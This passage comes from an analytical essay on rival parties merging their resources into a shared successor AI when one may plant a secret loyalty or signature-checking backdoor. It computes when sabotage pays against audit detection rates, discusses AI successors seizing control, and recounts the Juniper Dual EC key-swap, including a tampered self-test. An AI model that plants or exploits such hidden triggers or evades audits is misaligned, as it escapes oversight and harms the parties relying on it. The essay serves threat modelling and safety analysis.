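These figures rest on the assumptions that each side values every unit equally and cares only about its expected total, and that A knows B's estimates of p and q. They also require that B has no trigger of its own, a successful takeover destroys nothing, and an unsabotaged successor keeps to the agreed division. The last assumption is that B offers only terms that would satisfy it at its original level of suspicion. Without it, if q were only 0.5, B could in principle merge with a known saboteur for a share of 80, which would be worth 40 to B and leave A expecting 60.

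B could also keep part of its resources out of the merger. At pq = 0.4, if B held back 25 of its 50 units, it would expect 25 + 0.6 × 25 = 40, and an honest A would still get its full 50. But a successor working for A would control the other 75 units and could try to take B's 25. Holding resources back therefore helps only if B can defend them, and if both sides keep reserves they can defend, they have not really merged.

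A clean inspection can lower p if B suspects a hidden goal, but not if B suspects an undetectable backdoor. In that case, an honest A would have to earn B's trust through how the two sides built the successor.

The value of q is hard to estimate. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty in several models, and human readers confirmed the behaviour in 40% to 70% of the 20 conversations they read from each. But an unaltered model with 1.5 billion weights also gave loyal-looking answers to 70% of extreme prompts, so the planted loyalty may not have caused some of the apparent successes. A conversation is also much easier to influence than a takeover, which requires the new goal to persist and spread. If q were 0.5, an equal merger could survive a suspicion of up to 40%.

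### Deterring the saboteur

Ordinary training can give a model bad goals by accident, and threats of punishment can't prevent that. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that a human attacker, by contrast, has money, a career and freedom to lose, so defenders can deter an attack by making it too risky. The same reasoning applies to a rival with resources at stake.

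Suppose the sides have agreed on an even split, and B discovers sabotage before the hand-over with probability d. Discovery leads to war, which leaves A with 40. An undiscovered trigger works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves A with its honest 50, for an average of 90. Sabotage pays if

90(1 − d) + 40d > 50,

which means that d is below 80%. If B could also strip a guilty A of everything, the threshold would fall to about 44%. B's audits would still have to be good. With a detection rate of 22%, which an AI auditor achieved on the hardest models in AuditBench, A would expect about 70 from sabotage even under the harshest penalty.

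Penalties after the hand-over are weaker still, because a saboteur who succeeds controls everything that B could use to punish it. Banerjee and Aarne warn of a similar problem inside AI companies, where executives may face unprecedented temptation to plant loyalties during sudden jumps in AI capability, when control of a single system could be worth far more than usual.

Joint construction helps B because A has to act where B can see it. According to the post, an attacker has to reach into the training process from outside and may leave traces there, such as odd data, changes to the weights, or entries in access logs. A saboteur in an ordinary company may be able to tamper with those records, but in a merger B can keep its own.

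What B finds also affects how sure it can be of A's guilt. The post argues that a model might become fond of a prominent person by accident, so this would not incriminate that person much, whereas a loyalty that seemed designed to avoid detection would. Likewise, honest training could produce a slight tilt towards A, but nobody would believe it had produced a check for A's digital signature by chance. B is therefore less likely to find a trigger than a tilt, but A would find a trigger far harder to explain away.

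### A secret weapon cannot threaten

If A has a trigger, it might prefer to threaten B with it rather than use it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why secret weapons make poor threats. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

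In the film, the Soviet Union could have announced the machine without weakening it, but many real capabilities stop working once an opponent understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of the lost ability. Green and Long describe three options for the owner of such a capability. It can say nothing, which deters no one, claim to have the capability, which the opponent may not believe, or demonstrate it, which lets the opponent start work on a countermeasure.

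All of this applies to a trigger before the hand-over. A would gain from it only by keeping it secret, because B can refuse to merge if A reveals it, and a trigger in a successor that controls nothing is no use in a war.

After the hand-over, A can use a reliable trigger outright. A has reason to threaten instead only if using the trigger would destroy value or might fail. Suppose both rivals have survived, and an attempted takeover would destroy 20 of 100 units and succeed 70% of the time, with the winner taking the remaining 80. A expects 56 from the attempt and B expects 24. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 56 and 76 to an attempt, and A could demand 66 instead of its current 50.

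B should agree only if it believes the trigger exists, but A has good reason to make the same demand without one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that this problem underlies many conflicts. States could avoid the damage of war by sharing what they know about their own strength and resolve, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating. In his model, state A ignores state B's statements if B can make them without loss or risk, because B would say whatever led to the smallest demand. Fearon says a statement becomes informative when making it carries a burden or risk that a weaker state would not want to take on.

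With a *non-replicable* backdoor, whose triggers do not help observers make new ones, A can prove that it holds the key while giving up less. B picks a harmless message and sets up an isolated copy of the successor. A returns the message with a signature attached, and the copy starts acting for A. This gives B strong evidence that A holds the key, but B still cannot sign anything itself. This use of non-replicability is an inference from its definition. It would not work for the backdoor in random Fourier features, where comparing a message before and after the change reveals the key. For an ordinary classifier, B would also have to rule out that A had merely found a natural weakness in the model.

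The proof keeps the key secret, but B now knows what vulnerability to look for in the successor. B can try to remove it by asking the successor to refuse signed messages or to rebuild itself, and a successor that still holds the compromise goals has reason to help.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they can replace it and if the opponent may struggle to respond. A cannot replace a trigger in a finished successor. Whether B would struggle to respond depends on how quickly B or the successor could act. The same trade-off may explain the secrecy around CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, which the 2017 article describes. The United States kept it hidden because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

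Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests softening the trade-off by revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false technical details. Non-replicability would similarly let the holder show that a backdoor works while hiding how, but through mathematics instead of deception. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, argues that a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis in place of military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A's demand for 66 units would be an example of the first, with A revealing a trigger instead of using it.

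Secrecy also limits how A can test the trigger. Holmes warns that a weapon its owner has never practised with under realistic conditions may work badly or not at all. The same could be true of a goal switch that A has tried only on isolated copies, which lowers q for both threats and takeovers.

A persistent hidden goal is even less useful as a threat, because A cannot switch it on to prove it exists or promise to leave it off in return for a concession. If A told B about it before the hand-over, B would have a reason to fight and nothing to bargain for.

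### Promises that A cannot keep

B might try to buy A's trigger. But A could hand it over and keep a copy, so B would gain nothing from the purchase unless the two sides also removed the backdoor. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to fighting, but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

Mergers were supposed to solve the commitment problem, because a successor with fixed goals does not need to trust anyone's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes commitment problems as a major reason to fear a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A trustworthy shared successor would remove that reason, but it returns if one rival suspects the other of holding a trigger.

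In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. If the expected shift is large enough, the other state does better to attack while it still can. In the running example, B can get 40 by fighting today, but after the hand-over a trigger-holder could leave it with nothing. B may therefore fight even if it has no objection to the present division.

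Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind several of Fearon's cases, including disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. The resources that A and B would hand to their successor are of this kind, because each side would need those resources to enforce the bargain.

### When both sides hold triggers

B can plant a trigger too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible. Two rivals planting triggers in one successor would face a longer delay, because each might never discover the other's trigger.

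Suppose both triggers are certain to work and the one that arrives first wins. If both rivals leave triggers, each has an even chance of arriving first. Suppose also that each side's utility is the square root of its resources, so that extra units matter less to a side that already has many. A's expected utility is then:

| | B plants nothing | B plants a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **A plants nothing** | √50 ≈ 7.07 | 0 |
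| **A plants a trigger** | √100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |

A and B face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each is better off planting a trigger whatever the other does, but if both plant one, each expects 5 instead of the 7.07 it would expect if neither did.

Rivals who foresee this outcome might not merge, depending on how a war between them would end. If the war destroyed 20 units and left each side with 40, each would have a utility of about 6.3 and would rather fight. If the winner took all 80 remaining units, each would expect a utility of about 4.5 and would still merge, even knowing that both had cheated.

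If both rivals survive the hand-over, they also have to decide when to act. Fearon compares states in a similar position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again does not help, since the loser of the first encounter does not survive it.

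In his model, peace requires that the advantage of striking first not exceed the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to share, and a struggle over the successor costs each of them 10. If whoever acts first wins 90% of the time, acting first is worth 90 − 10 = 80 units. Each side would then need at least 80 units to leave its trigger alone, which no division of 100 can provide. If the first mover wins only 60% of the time, each side needs 50, so an even split is just enough.

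The advantage of holding a trigger is probably closer to the higher figure, because a successor that has joined A would block messages from B. Nuclear powers can deter each other because each expects to be able to strike back after an attack. B can't rely on its trigger in the same way if the successor no longer accepts B's messages.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and attacking first also had political drawbacks. He thinks such advantages more often raise the risk of war by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep. His reasons for doubt are weaker for two trigger-holders, because after the handover there may be no allies or public to offend, and the struggle could be over before anyone else noticed.

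The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes limiting the damage from failed bargaining through *simulated conflict*. The sides bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if talks fail they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Two trigger-holders could in principle settle their contest this way. They would need a system that both trusted to run the simulation and enforce the result, and they lack one if each has sabotaged the successor. The Center also warns that agents may demand more if they expect this protection. A rival that expected a harmless settlement would have one more reason to plant a trigger.

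### When someone else takes the backdoor

A also has to worry that someone else will use its backdoor. This seems to have happened to Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs the case from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the software that ran Juniper's NetScreen devices, which customers used to encrypt traffic between networks.

Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. From 2008, ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, a generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Dual EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows the secret number d for which

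P = dQ

can predict the generator's future output after seeing a short stretch of it, in four steps:

1. The generator holds a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of one coordinate of the resulting point.
2. In ScreenOS, an observer saw 30 of that coordinate's 32 bytes and could try all 65,536 possibilities for the rest.
3. Multiplying the right point by d gives d·sQ = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number.
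4. The observer can then calculate later random numbers, and from them the keys that protect a connection.

Without d, the output looks random as far as anyone publicly knows. Dual EC therefore works like a backdoor, with Q as the lock and d as the key. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported on leaked documents that strongly implied the NSA had designed the generator to be vulnerable.

Juniper replied that it used its own Q and passed the output through a second generator, which would have stopped the attack. The reconstruction found that a programming error kept the second generator from running. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing the error. Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company chose its Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d.

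In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer of a built-in test so that the test still passed. From then until December 2015, Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's Q. Whoever knew the d for the new Q could read customers' traffic, and anyone who had the d for the original Q could no longer use it. The intruder did not need to steal the original d. The altered software's output was indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so no amount of testing the output would have revealed the change. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers installed their own Q on a real device and decrypted its connections.

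The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only its owner can exploit. In the Juniper case, such a weakness changed owners, and the intruder only had to replace a few constants. Adding a backdoor to a clean program usually takes extensive changes that reviewers may notice.

In a shared successor, the corresponding constant is the verification key in A's signature check. Non-replicability stops B from making A's triggers, but not from replacing that key with its own. If B found the check, it could expose A and go to war, with an expected payoff of 40. It could also say nothing, change the key and go ahead with the merger, which would be worth 90 to B if the trigger worked 80% of the time.

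This possibility should make A more cautious. If B seizes the backdoor, A expects only 10 units, since it keeps its half only when the stolen trigger fails. Sabotage then pays for A only if

90(1 − d) + 10d > 50,

where d is again the probability that B discovers it. A would need that probability to be below 50%, compared with 80% if B responded by going to war. The 50% figure is the same for any value of q, because A stands to lose exactly as much from B's trigger as it would gain from its own.

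A could test its trigger on a copy of the finished successor to see whether the key had changed. If the test failed, A could hardly complain without admitting it had planted a trigger, though it could still find an excuse to withdraw. B would therefore want to make the swap after A's last test. The rivals can prevent this by freezing the weights and recording a digital fingerprint before the final inspections, so that both would see any later change.

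Anyone who discovers a stolen backdoor has to remove the backdoor itself as well as the intruder's access to it. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, which left the devices open to anyone who knew the original d. The company committed to removing Dual EC from its random-number system only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.
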